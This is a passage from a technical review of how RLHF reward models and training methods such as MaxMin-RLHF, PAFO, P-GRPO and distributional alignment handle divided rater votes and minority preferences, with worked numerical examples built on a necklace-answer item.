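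Keeping every label also keeps every mistake, so a model may learn to predict a minority opinion that doesn't exist. Basile and colleagues list separating error from real disagreement as an open problem. This is a poor reason to store only majority labels, because a majority vote removes considered dissent along with the mistakes. A developer who has each rater's labels can remove mistakes later if she finds a way to identify them.

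Davani and colleagues suggest improving results by using only the raters whose labels the model predicts best. But they warn that choosing raters to improve predictions of the majority label could exclude minority views even more than a majority vote does.

Finally, many raters label too few items for a model to learn their habits. Davani and colleagues got somewhat better results on the emotion data after they dropped the 29 raters with fewer than 1,000 training labels. MultiPref's raters gave only about 184 labels each. Large language models seem to need far fewer labels, since the team that came second in the contest put only ten examples from each rater into its prompts. But every rater in the contest's test data had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well these systems would predict the judgments of new people, including most of a chatbot's users, who have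 never labeled anything for its developer.

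## What does a reward model learn from a split vote, and whose judgments does it represent?

Suppose a developer keeps every label for the necklace item, and 60 of 100 raters chose the short answer. Her reward model uses the labels to give each answer a score, and a language model then learns to write answers that score well. The 40 raters who wanted the long answer could lose their influence at either step.

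### From votes to scores

Training looks for the score gap with the lowest average penalty. When 60% of the rows favour the short answer, that is the gap at which the Bradley–Terry formula gives 60%:

s(short) − s(long) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

In this ideal case the split survives, since anyone who reads the two scores can work back to 60/40.

If the developer keeps only the majority label, nothing holds the gap down, because the penalty keeps falling as the gap widens.

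In practice the gap stays finite, partly because developers stop training early and partly because a reward model uses the same parameters for every item. Suppose it is trained on many items that each pair a short answer with a long one, 60% of raters prefer the short answer on each item, and the model can't distinguish between the items. With one label per item, the gap is still 0.405. Majority labels favour the short answer on more than 60% of items, so the gap is 0.77 with five raters per item and nearly 4 with 101. Under majority vote, adding raters per item therefore makes the reward model more confident.

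### From scores to answers

In the next step, reinforcement learning raises the language model's average score but charges it for drifting away from its starting point. The model tries to maximize

average score − penalty weight × drift

where drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely the model's answers have become than they were at the start. Without this charge, the model could produce strange text that happens to score well. With two possible answers, the best solution is

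share of A / share of B = (starting share of A / starting share of B) × e^((s(A) − s(B)) / penalty weight)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, point out that a penalty weight below 1 exaggerates the majority in a split vote. If the score gap is ln(0.6/0.4), dividing it by the weight raises the odds of 1.5 to the power of 1/weight. At a weight of 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, so a model that began by giving each answer half the time ends up giving the short one 98% of the time. At a weight of 1, it would give the short one 60% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically use weights between 0.01 and 0.1, and that direct preference optimization leads to the same solution.

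| Vote split | Majority's answer at weight 1 | At weight 0.1 | At weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| 80/20 | 80% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

The model goes so far because the penalty for drifting is small. Moving from 50% to 98% raises the average score by about 0.2. The penalty for that move is 0.06 at a weight of 0.1, but 0.6 at a weight of 1.

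The reward model can therefore reflect a minority preference that the language model loses in training. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse" and stress that it happens even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. With no penalty, the language model gives only the majority's answer even when the split is 51/49.

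A weight of 1 doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the result also depends on the model's initial behaviour. If the model began by giving the short answer 10% of the time, it would end at 14% with a weight of 1 and at 87% with a weight of 0.1. Xiao and colleagues object to the usual penalty because it pulls the model towards the behaviour of a starting model that nobody has yet adjusted to people's preferences.

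These figures describe the exact optimum for two fixed answers, which real training usually doesn't reach, but the tendency still appears in practice. Slocum and colleagues trained a small model on Anthropic's preference data and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. Its stories often gave the doctor the same name and the same relationship to the patient.

Whether the sharpening does harm depends on why the raters disagreed. If the 40 votes for the long answer were mistakes, the developer should want the model to ignore them, and Slocum and colleagues accept that sharpening can remove noise much as a majority vote does. Even for matters of taste, copying the split isn't obviously better. A model that always gives the short answer satisfies 60% of people, while one that gives the short answer to a random 60% and the long answer to the rest satisfies 52% (0.6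 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

Variety is more useful when people can ask again, or when they want to know the range of views on a contested question. It can also help with hard problems. Slocum and colleagues describe a geometry problem that can be solved only with coordinates, when 60% of the preferred training solutions use classical constructions. A model that has learned to use only the majority's method may fail on every attempt.

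### When there are more than two responses

With two responses, the more popular one always gets the higher score. With three or more, it may not.

A standard reward model reads only the prompt and the response, so it can't observe who the rater is. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such unobserved influences on raters' choices hidden context. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, they proved that when hidden context is present, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which raters compare every pair equally often.

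Suppose the necklace item has a third response, which is very long. Sixty percent of raters prefer the short answer, then the long one, then the very long one. The other 40% like detail, within reason, so they prefer the long answer, then the very long one, then the short one.

| Response | Against short | Against long | Against very long | Average win rate | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
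| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| Long | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| Very long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

60% of people prefer the short answer to each of the others, but the reward model gives the long answer the highest score because everyone prefers it to the very long one. These scores would predict that only 42% of people prefer the short answer to the long one. A language model that started out equally likely to give each answer and was trained on these scores with a penalty weight of 0.1 would give the long answer about 95% of the time.

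Here pooling favours the minority's first choice. That may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks the long answer last. But if the developer had left the very long answer, which hardly anyone wants, out of her dataset, the short one would have won. Which raters get their way can therefore depend on which other responses the developer happened to include.

Siththaranjan and colleagues add that the Borda count gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer the very long answer to the long one, the long answer's average win rate would drop to 40% and the short one would win. A single crowdworker who sees a few pairs could hardly do this, but an organized group might.

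The hidden context can also be the question raters were answering. One part of Anthropic's public preference data records which response raters found more helpful, and another records which they found less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response.

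| Training labels | Scored the harmful response higher on jailbreaks | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its ability to judge helpfulness, but on a quarter of the jailbreaks it gave the higher score to a response that training on the harmlessness labels alone would nearly always have led it to reject. These raters had different instructions, so the result doesn't show a conflict between groups of people. But a reward model that can't distinguish labels by the question each rater was answering can't distinguish them by rater either.

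Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled scores still rank responses correctly by average benefit when the hidden differences affect every response in the same way, as random error of equal size does. The ranking can be wrong when people differ more over some responses than others.

### Weak and strong preferences

A comparison shows which response a rater prefers, but not how much it matters to her. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users gain one point of benefit when the chatbot leaves the grant out, and 20% lose 20 points because they don't find out how to pay for college. Leaving it out lowers the average benefit by 3.2 points, but the reward model is trained on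 an 80/20 vote for leaving it out.

More raters can't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank responses by their average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Two populations can cast identical votes even when different responses are best for them on average. But the researchers also warn that a system that gave the most weight to whoever felt most strongly could be quite dangerous.

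Ratings of strength, such as MultiPref's "significantly better", supply some of the missing information. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested such ratings on HelpSteer3, a later dataset from NVIDIA. When all but one of an item's raters agreed on the better response, the remaining rater was more likely to agree if the others' ratings were stronger. This is evidence that the ratings are informative, but it doesn't show that raters use "significantly better" in the same way.

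Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average benefit people can lose when a model is trained on pooled comparisons. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average benefit any model could achieve to the average benefit of the trained model. A distortion of 1 would mean no loss, and a distortion of 3 would mean that people might get only a third of the possible benefit.

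Each person in their model gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each response and chooses between responses according to her own Bradley–Terry formula. People choose less consistently when they care less, so their choices carry some information about how strong their preferences are. The amount depends on a number they call the temperature, which sets how decisive people are. At a temperature of 5, someone who gets the full benefit from one response and none from the other picks the first 99.3% of the time.

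Even so, some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 4.8% of users get a benefit of 1 from response A and nothing from any other response, while the other 95.2% get nothing from A and a benefit of 0.02 from every other response. At a temperature of 5, the large group leans only slightly against A and the small group votes for it almost every time, so A splits the vote evenly with each of the others. Yet A's average benefit is 0.048, compared with 0.019 for each other response.

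The small group's feelings are 50 times as strong, but its members can't do more than vote for A every time. Every response in this example wins half its comparisons, so if each user supplies only one comparison, no method can tell which response is A. The general lower limit on distortion in this situation is

(temperature / 2) × (1 + e^(−temperature)) / (1 − e^(−temperature))

which is about 2.5 at a temperature of 5. Standard RLHF without a drift penalty has a worst case somewhere above that and no higher than its square, about 6.4.

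A limit on drift can make things much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, for which the following numbers work at a temperature of 5:

| Response | Benefit to 97% of users | Benefit to 3% of users | Average benefit | How often it beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 | 3.2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.030 | 3.6% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.970 | – |

Suppose nearly all the comparisons in the dataset involve C. The scores of A and B then depend mainly on how often each beats C, so B scores higher than A. This matters only if the language model can't learn to give C. If it almost never gave C to begin with, the limit on drift prevents it from learning to, leaving only A and B. Training then pushes it towards B, which is useless to 97% of users.

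In this family of cases, the distortion grows exponentially with the temperature. But these are worst cases, and they require a dataset full of responses that the starting model would hardly ever write. Developers often collect comparisons between the starting model's own responses instead, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get in that setting. Their results still count against the idea that pooling simply lets the majority decide. In this case 3 users in 100 get their way, and in the Pell Grant example 20 in 100 lose a great deal.

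Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that a pooled reward serves a hypothetical average user who may match no real person. This isn't always a drawback, because a response that few people rank first can still be acceptable to everyone, as the long necklace answer shows. The objection is stronger when people's tastes form separate clusters and the average falls between them.

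### Can a reward model recognize a divided item?

All of this assumes that the reward model has learned the vote splits correctly. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether real reward models do. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, using either majority labels or every rater's label as a separate row. They then measured each version's confidence on 500 new items, meaning the probability that its scores implied for the higher-scoring response. A model that had learned the splits should be less confident when raters disagree.

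| Labels used in training (MultiPref) | Items where raters agreed | Items most raters called a tie | Items where raters diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 78.6% | 66% | 79.8% |
| Every label | 66.9% | 58% | 66.3% |

The reward model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident on divided items than on agreed ones. The version trained on every label was less confident overall, but its confidence still barely differed between divided and agreed items. Both versions recognized ties to some extent, so they had learned something about when two responses are equally good, but not when people want different things.

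Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small score gap identifies items on which raters had strong opposing preferences. On a measure where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, the majority-label version scored 0.458 and the every-label version 0.438. Two large public reward models also scored below 0.5, one from Skywork at 0.494 and one from NVIDIA at 0.400. On HelpSteer2, all the models that give each response a single score were between 0.48 and 0.49.

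The fall in confidence from about 80% to 66% would hardly affect the language model, so the minority would gain little from it. If the language model starts out equally likely to give either response and the penalty weight is 0.1, training it with a reward model that is 66% confident still leads it to give the preferred response 99.9% of the time.

### Why keeping every label didn't help

Part of the explanation is probably that the reward model gives each response one score. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses: accurate and short, accurate and long, flawed and short, flawed and long. All raters value accuracy at 1 point. Half also value a long answer at 3 points, and the other half value a short one at 3 points.

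When raters compare an accurate response with a flawed one of the same length, 73% will choose the accurate one. When the lengths differ, half the raters favor the accurate response by 4 points and the other half favor the flawed one by 2 points, so the accurate response gets only 55% of the vote. A reward model that had learned these splits would give the two responses a wide gap in score in the first case and a narrow one in the second.

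No set of single scores can do that, because the average gap must be the same whether or not the lengths differ. There are two pairs of each kind, and the two gaps always add up to the scores of the two accurate responses minus the scores of the two flawed ones. If the pairs are equally common, the best compromise is to predict 64% for all of them. Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern when they kept every label, with lower confidence everywhere and no separation between agreed and divided items.

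This can't be the whole explanation, because a reward model also takes the prompt as input. It could learn to keep its scores close together when a prompt tends to divide people, such as a request that some raters think a chatbot should refuse. With only four labels per item, the model may have had too little evidence to learn which prompts divide people.

Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that predict a spread of scores for each response, and the best of these detected divided items better than chance on both datasets. No model could do this from the text if most split votes in MultiPref were accidents, so the text must contain some clues that the single-score models missed.

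AI models that judge responses directly have a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues gave one a standard prompt for comparing chatbots, and on MultiPref it declared a winner about as often when raters were divided (73.8% of items) as when they agreed (73.1%). On HelpSteer2 it declared a winner somewhat less often on divided items (57.3%) than on agreed ones (64.6%).

When raters were divided between a response that did what the user asked and one that refused, the judge favoured the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. It would therefore give lower scores to a chatbot that refused whenever some users would want a refusal, even though many raters preferred that policy.

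### Whose opinions do the scores match?

A different way to find out whom a reward model represents is to compare its scores with public opinion. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, did this for seven open reward models. The method treats a reward model as if it were a group of people answering a survey:

1. Pair a survey question with each of its possible answers and have the reward model score every pair.
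2. Convert the scores into shares that add up to 100%. Scores of 1, 0 and −1, for example, become 67%, 24% and 9%.
3. Measure the distance between these shares and the shares of a demographic group that chose each answer.
4. Average over all the questions and rescale, so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the worst possible.

One set of 493 questions, covering 60 groups, came from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, and another set came from PRISM. How closely a model matched people in general depended mostly on which model it was. The match with PRISM participants as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930.

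The models were more consistent in which groups they matched best and worst. When Elle ranked the 60 American groups from best to worst match, the rankings for different models had an average correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the South and people with less formal education. They were also a good match for people with incomes below $30,000 and those who chose "Other" as their political party. They were the worst match for some religious groups and people with more extreme political views.

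Elle considers this pattern worrying, because a bias that many reward models share could spread to many language models. But the pattern may come partly from the method. Suppose a reward model gives three ordered answers the same score, so each gets a share of 33%. A group that splits 40%, 35% and 25% would get a match score of 0.93, and a group that splits 85%, 10% and 5% would get 0.60. The second group scores lower only because its members agree more with one another. People with strong religious or political commitments probably agree more on many survey questions, so a model that scores the answers almost equally would appear to represent them badly.

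The size of a model's scores also affects how well it matches each group. Doubling them all would make its shares more lopsided and change every match, although the same answers would still score highest. Elle acknowledges that only relative preferences count in training and therefore relies more on the rankings of groups than on the raw figures. But the rankings are affected too, because the same flat shares favour groups with mixed opinions in every model.

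Elle also tried to make the reward models reflect a group's views by adding text to the prompt. Some prompts began with a short self-description, such as "I was born as a female". Others included an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question about the trait together with its answer. Across 12 traits, these additions had very small effects, and most models matched a group's views better without them. So a developer can't assume that specifying a group in the prompt will make a reward model reflect that group's views.

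Most of these results date from the third quarter of 2024, and the seven reward models are well behind current ones, which may follow such instructions better. The study also measures opinions on survey questions, which are only loosely related to whether someone likes a particular answer, such as a long one about necklaces.

### Accuracy on minority preferences

The most direct test would be to score a reward model on the labels of people who often disagree with the majority. Such tests seem rare. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) observe in *PAFO* that even research on reward models for individual users mostly reports average accuracy and seldom checks how accuracy varies between people.

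Zhao and colleagues ran a test of this kind on two datasets. In Personal-LLM, they defined the minority as the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support among the others. In DSP, they assigned each user one of five preference types. Two types made up 85% of users, and three minority types made up 5% each. They then trained a standard Bradley–Terry reward model on everyone's labels and measured how often it predicted each group's choices.

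| Dataset | Majority users | Minority users |
|---|---|---|
| Personal-LLM | 87.9% | 56.7% |
| DSP | 78.8% | 31.5% |

For minority users in DSP, the reward model was right less than half the time. It had learned what most people like and applied it to people who usually like something else. If it predicted the majority's choice equally well on every item, the figures imply that the minority wanted the opposite response on about 80% of items in DSP and 40% in Personal-LLM. The problem isn't visible in the average accuracy over all DSP users, which was 71.7%. Some reward models that also used information about individual users did even worse for the minority in Personal-LLM.

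We can infer little about real raters from the size of these gaps, because the researchers built the groups to differ. The votes in Personal-LLM come from reward models, and the DSP users are combinations of assigned types. Real people's tastes overlap more, and someone in the minority on length may be in the majority on accuracy or tone.

An audit of real raters would have to follow individuals across many items to see whether a reward model's errors fall on the same people. Counting how often the model predicts minority labels isn't enough, because a model that always predicts the majority's choice gets all of them wrong by definition. If every item splits 75/25, such a model is right for 75% of labels, but it could be right three times in four for every rater, or always right for three quarters of raters and always wrong for the rest.

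MultiPref could support a small version of this test. Its raters gave about 184 labels each, enough to estimate one person's accuracy to within about 3.5 percentage points if the developer left that person's items out of training. The developer would also have to ask the raters with low accuracy some questions again, to tell careless raters from those with unusual but consistent tastes.

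## Can a reward model be trained to keep minority judgments?

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer the short necklace answer and 40 prefer the long one. If the developer doesn't want her language model to ignore the 40, she first has to decide what it should do instead. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish goals that are easy to confuse. The model could cover both views in one reply, for instance by answering in two sentences and offering more detail. It could give the long answer to the people who want it. Or it could match the raters' shares by giving the long answer 40% of the time.

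Reflecting the split in people's preferences can conflict with giving as many people as possible the answer they prefer. If most people prefer the short answer, always giving that answer satisfies more of them than choosing at random in proportion to the share who prefer each answer.

### Scores with a spread

Instead of giving each response a single score, a reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained predicts two numbers: a mean score, and a variance that describes how far raters' opinions of the response differ. Training works as follows:

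1. The model predicts a mean and a variance for both responses to a prompt.
2. Subtracting one response's scores from the other's gives a bell curve of differences, which is wider when the variances are larger.
3. Fixed cut-offs divide the curve into labels. A difference of less than 0.5 points is a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 points is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant one.
4. The area of each region is the predicted share of raters who would give that label. Training moves these shares towards the labels that raters really gave.

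Suppose the short answer's mean is 1 point higher and the differences have a standard deviation of 4. The model predicts that 45% of raters find the short answer significantly better, 27% find the long one significantly better, and 10% declare a tie. If the mean difference and standard deviation were both an eighth as large, 67% would declare a tie. In both cases, the short answer has a 60% chance of scoring higher with a random rater. A Bradley–Terry model trained on forced choices would learn the same gap for both items, although raters are divided over one and nearly indifferent about the other.

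Single-score models did worse than guessing at identifying divided items, as measured by AUROC. This is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided item as more divided than a randomly chosen item on which raters agreed. Predicting the spread raised AUROC from 0.458 to 0.615 on MultiPref. On HelpSteer2, a related version that predicts how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5 raised it from 0.482 to 0.648.

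Zhang and colleagues describe this as an improvement of 0.16, but the gain over guessing is 0.12 on MultiPref and 0.15 on HelpSteer2. The new models still put more than a third of pairs in the wrong order. The spread did not reduce accuracy on MultiPref, where both kinds of model predicted about 66% of individual raters' choices.

Unless the developer uses the spread, it doesn't affect the language model's output. The short answer still has the higher mean, so reinforcement learning on the means would train the language model to give the short answer nearly every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divided items from training or treating them differently. Removing the necklace item would leave the language model with whatever tendency it had before.

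The developer could instead train the model to ask how much detail the user wants, but the AI judges that many developers use for testing may penalize this. When prompts were unclear, one such judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to responses that asked for clarification.

### The worst-off group first

Another approach is to train a separate reward model for each group of raters. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argued that a single reward model can't represent groups that want different things. With unlimited data, a single model learns the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by group size. If the majority picks the short answer 95% of the time, the minority picks it 5% of the time, and the groups are split 60/40, the average is 59%. That is 36 points from the majority's figure and 54 from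 the minority's. If the minority shrinks to 10% of raters, the average rises to 86%, which is 81 points from the minority's figure.

Chakraborty and colleagues proved that the pooled reward must differ from a group's own reward by at least a certain amount, which grows as the group gets smaller and its preferences more distinctive. They call this an impossibility result, and it is one in the sense that a single set of scores can't match two different sets. Even so, the majority doesn't always get its first choice, as the example with three necklace answers showed.

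They also trained a single reward model on labels from two groups of users simulated by GPT-4, and varied the groups' sizes.

| Majority users per minority user | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage had already happened at two to one, when the minority still made up a third of users.

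Their alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, doesn't require anyone to know the groups in advance, but it does require each rater's ID and several labels from each person:

1. Choose a number of groups and start a reward model for each.
2. Assign every rater to the reward model that best predicts her labels.
3. Retrain each reward model on its own raters, and repeat the assignment until it stops changing.
4. Train the language model in small steps. At each step, find the group whose average score is lowest and adjust the model to raise that score.

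In one test, the resulting language model beat its starting version 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. Ordinary training with ten majority users per minority user gave win rates of 55.1% for the majority and 45.1% for the minority. GPT-4 both played the users and judged the results, and there were only 50 test prompts, so small differences mean little.

For the necklace item, suppose each group gets a benefit of 1 from its favourite answer and 0 from the other. Ignoring the penalty for drift, this method would give each answer half the time, because any other mix leaves one group with less than 0.5. If the model could also write a medium-length answer that gave everyone a benefit of 0.55, it would always give that one. A developer who maximized the average benefit would instead choose the short answer, because 60% of people prefer it, which makes the average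 0.6.

The 50/50 result doesn't depend on the groups' sizes. If only 1 rater in 100 wanted the long answer, the model would still give it half the time, and the average benefit would fall from 0.99 to 0.5. It is also hard to tell which group is worst off, because adding ten points to all of one group's scores makes that group look better off without changing its predicted choices. A developer therefore needs a common starting point, such as each group's average score for the original language model.

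A small group also supplies few labels, so its reward model may be poor. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) repeated one of the original experiments with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20% to bring the two groups close to parity. The paper's method learns a shared set of features, such as accuracy or tone, from everyone's labels, and then learns only how much weight each group gives to each feature. Raters who like short answers can then help the model learn what an accurate long answer looks like. The method raised win rates by up to 20% compared with MaxMin-RLHF.

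### Different scores for different users

A developer who knows something about each user doesn't need one answer for everyone. A personal reward model takes in information about the user, such as their past choices, along with the prompt and response. It can therefore score the short necklace answer higher for one person than for another.

A personal reward model can still neglect people with unusual tastes, because most of its training examples come from everyone else. Zhao and colleagues propose a three-stage method called PAFO. They first train a personal reward model on everyone's labels, which in practice makes it a specialist in the majority's taste. They then train a copy of it further on each minority group's labels, which produces a specialist for each group. Finally, they train one of the minority specialists on all the data. For each pair of responses, it learns to reproduce both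 the rater's own choice and the score gap given by the specialist for that rater's group.

| Accuracy of the reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personal, trained on everyone | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
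| Extra weight on minority labels | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The minority specialist is the most accurate for minority users but does badly for everyone else. PAFO keeps some of that gain with no real loss for the majority. But most of its advantage over a standard reward model comes from having information about the user, which accounts for 38 of the 43 points on DSP. The special training adds the other five. Simply giving minority labels more weight comes within two points of PAFO for minority users, though on DSP the majority loses about two points. PAFO needs group labels only during training, so a chatbot using it wouldn't need a new user's group label, but it would still need some of her past choices.

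A personal reward model still has to influence what the language model writes. Many developers now use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which the language model writes several responses and training reinforces those that score above the average of the set. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, object that this treats scores from different kinds of user as interchangeable. Their version, P-GRPO, compares each score with all earlier scores from the same preference group:

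advantage = (score − group's average score) / group's usual spread

Suppose responses usually score 0.8 with people who like short answers and 0.3 with people who like detail, with a usual spread of 0.1 among those who like detail. If a long answer scores 0.4 with someone who likes detail, it is 0.1 above that group's usual score, so its advantage is +1 and training reinforces it, even though 0.4 is far below the 0.8 that is usual in the other group.

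Wang and colleagues at Apple mainly tested the method on predicting which film a person would watch next, grouping users by their profiles. Accuracy rose from 71.9% with ordinary GRPO to 75.7%, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups narrowed only slightly, from 12.5 to 11.3 points. The gain disappeared when the researchers assigned people to groups at random, which suggests that it came from real differences in taste. About 20 groups worked best, and with many more there were too few examples in each.

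People also belong to more than one group. A 52-year-old jeweller is both a jeweller and a person over 50, and ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations, most with hardly any raters. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) keep a mix of answers for each group instead of learning each combination separately. Their method combines the mixes for the groups a user belongs to, then updates them from a single comparison by that user. With enough data, it guarantees that no fixed mix of answers would be much more popular than the method's own answers within any group.

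They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, meaning that the best fixed mix would have given its members 8% more benefit. It was 1.28 with a method that gives everyone the same mix. The amount of data needed depends on the size of the smallest group. Reaching the same precision takes about eight times as many total comparisons for a group with 5% of the raters as for one with 40%.

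Training a model on majority labels may make it less able to give the minority view when users ask for it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three language models towards one side of everyday questions about cultural values, such as whether to put the individual or the group first. As training went on, the models gave that side's answer by default, but they became worse at giving the other side's answer when explicitly told to, although they had done this well at the start.

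In most of these failures, the model could no longer recognize which answer matched the requested view. Extra training on recognition alone restored much of the ability and mostly left the default unchanged. These experiments deliberately used one-sided data, so a model trained on split votes might lose less. But majority labels from a hundred raters are also one-sided, even when the raters were split.

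### Matching the mix of answers

The developer can also train the language model directly on the shares. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) did this with a small model and about 1,500 questions from Pew surveys. One question was how high a priority the US government should give to spending more on education. Of the people surveyed, 54% called it a top priority, 34% called it important but not a top priority, and the rest chose a lower priority or none. Jo used these shares as soft labels in training.

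Jo measured how much of the predicted vote would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, to match the real vote. On questions the model had not seen, training reduced this distance from 0.22 to 0.13. Uniformly lowering the original model's confidence reduced it to 0.17, so more than half of the improvement may come from lower confidence rather than better knowledge of public opinion.

The training made the survey model worse at multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. Another version, trained on the game show *Family Feud*, left about a third of its short stories unfinished and wrote jokes without punchlines. These results come from a model with only a billion parameters, and larger models may degrade less.

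Dierking and colleagues propose a method in which the developer sets a target for how often each view should appear, such as 60% short answers and 40% long ones. An AI judge classifies the view in each response, and training raises the average reward while keeping the mix close to the target. They prove that the best solution differs from ordinary RLHF only in how often each view appears. Within each view, the model still favours the same responses.

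In their experiments, the method increased the reward on one cultural dimension while moving the mix of views on another closer to the target. A developer can set the target without a vote. For example, she could choose 50/50 for a political question, however the raters split, because she thinks both sides deserve equal space.

### The 60/40 item under each method

| Method | Data it needs | Reply to the necklace question | What more raters add |
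|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | One label per item | The short answer, almost always | Certainty about which answer is more popular |
| Mean and spread | Several labels on each training item | The short answer, unless the developer acts on the spread | A better estimate of how divided people are |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Rater IDs and several labels per person | Each answer half the time, or a medium-length one | More accurate scores for small groups |
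| PAFO | Users' past choices, and group labels during training | The answer this user is likely to prefer | More examples of rare tastes |
| P-GRPO | User profiles and preference groups | The answer that suits this user's group | A more reliable standard for each group |
| Brodkey and colleagues' method | One comparison per person, and group membership | A mix chosen for this user's groups | Enough data to serve small groups |
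| Matching the mix | Many labels per item, or a target set by the developer | The short answer 60% of the time | A more accurate target |

Unlike majority voting, the other methods can use extra raters to make the minority's preferences clearer, but to match the mix of judgments on a single item, the developer needs many labels on that item.

Sorting people into groups takes many labels from each person. Suppose one group picks the longer response 80% of the time and the other picks it 20% of the time. One label would place a rater in the right group 80% of the time, and five would do so 94% of the time. Only items that divide the groups help, so if one item in four does, getting five useful labels takes about 20 labels per person. MultiPref's average of 184 would be plenty, but the roughly six conversations per person in PRISM would not be enough. A user who has never rated anything can't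 be placed without other information.

The evidence for the group methods is also weaker than the results suggest, because the researchers mostly created the groups themselves. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that averaging systematically disadvantages minorities, but it also relies on controlled data and leaves tests on production datasets to future work. On PRISM, which contains real people's preferences, personal information barely improved predictions, so it is unclear how much these methods would help with ordinary preference data.

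### Which minorities count?

MaxMin-RLHF groups raters by their labels, but the developer chooses the number of groups. With two groups, raters who like detail might get their own reward model while those who like humour are grouped with the majority. Using more groups leaves fewer raters in each.

Some groups may also consist of careless raters. Mukherjee and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the worst-off group is the one whose ideal language model would spread its responses most evenly. Their result concerns real preferences, but a group that clicked at random would fit the same description, because its labels don't consistently favour anything. Unless the developer had already identified these raters with repeat questions, much of the training could then go towards satisfying people who had expressed no preference.

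Group labels can hide the same kind of disagreement that majority labels do. If 55% of jewellers prefer the long necklace answer, a chatbot that gives it to every jeweller disappoints the other 45%. Brodkey and colleagues' method gets close to the best possible outcome when a group's members share a favourite answer. But if group membership is unrelated to people's tastes, the method's worst case is no better than that of a single policy for everyone. Wu and Bodhwani recommend using demographic categories to define and check whom a model represents, rather than assuming that everyone in a category shares one viewpoint.

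Personal models avoid this problem but create others. Gârbacea, who supports them, describes several risks. A model that learns what a person likes to hear may stop showing her other views, or make her current opinions so comfortable that she doesn't change her mind. The same knowledge could help a company or a political campaign manipulate her. And some people consistently prefer false or harmful responses. A reward model can't distinguish them from people who consistently prefer detail, because both groups are predictable minorities in the data.

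Gârbacea's answer is to limit what a model may personalize:

- It can freely adapt its length, format, tone and technical level to the user.
- On sensitive or value-laden topics, it can adapt only with safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what it has learned about them.
- It should keep the same standards for everyone on factual accuracy, safety and harm to other people.

She also argues that a pooled model manipulates people by pushing everyone towards the same norms. This is a reasonable objection to pooling, but the two risks aren't equivalent. Outsiders can test a pooled model's leanings because everyone gets the same model, while a personal model might mislead one user without anyone else seeing it.

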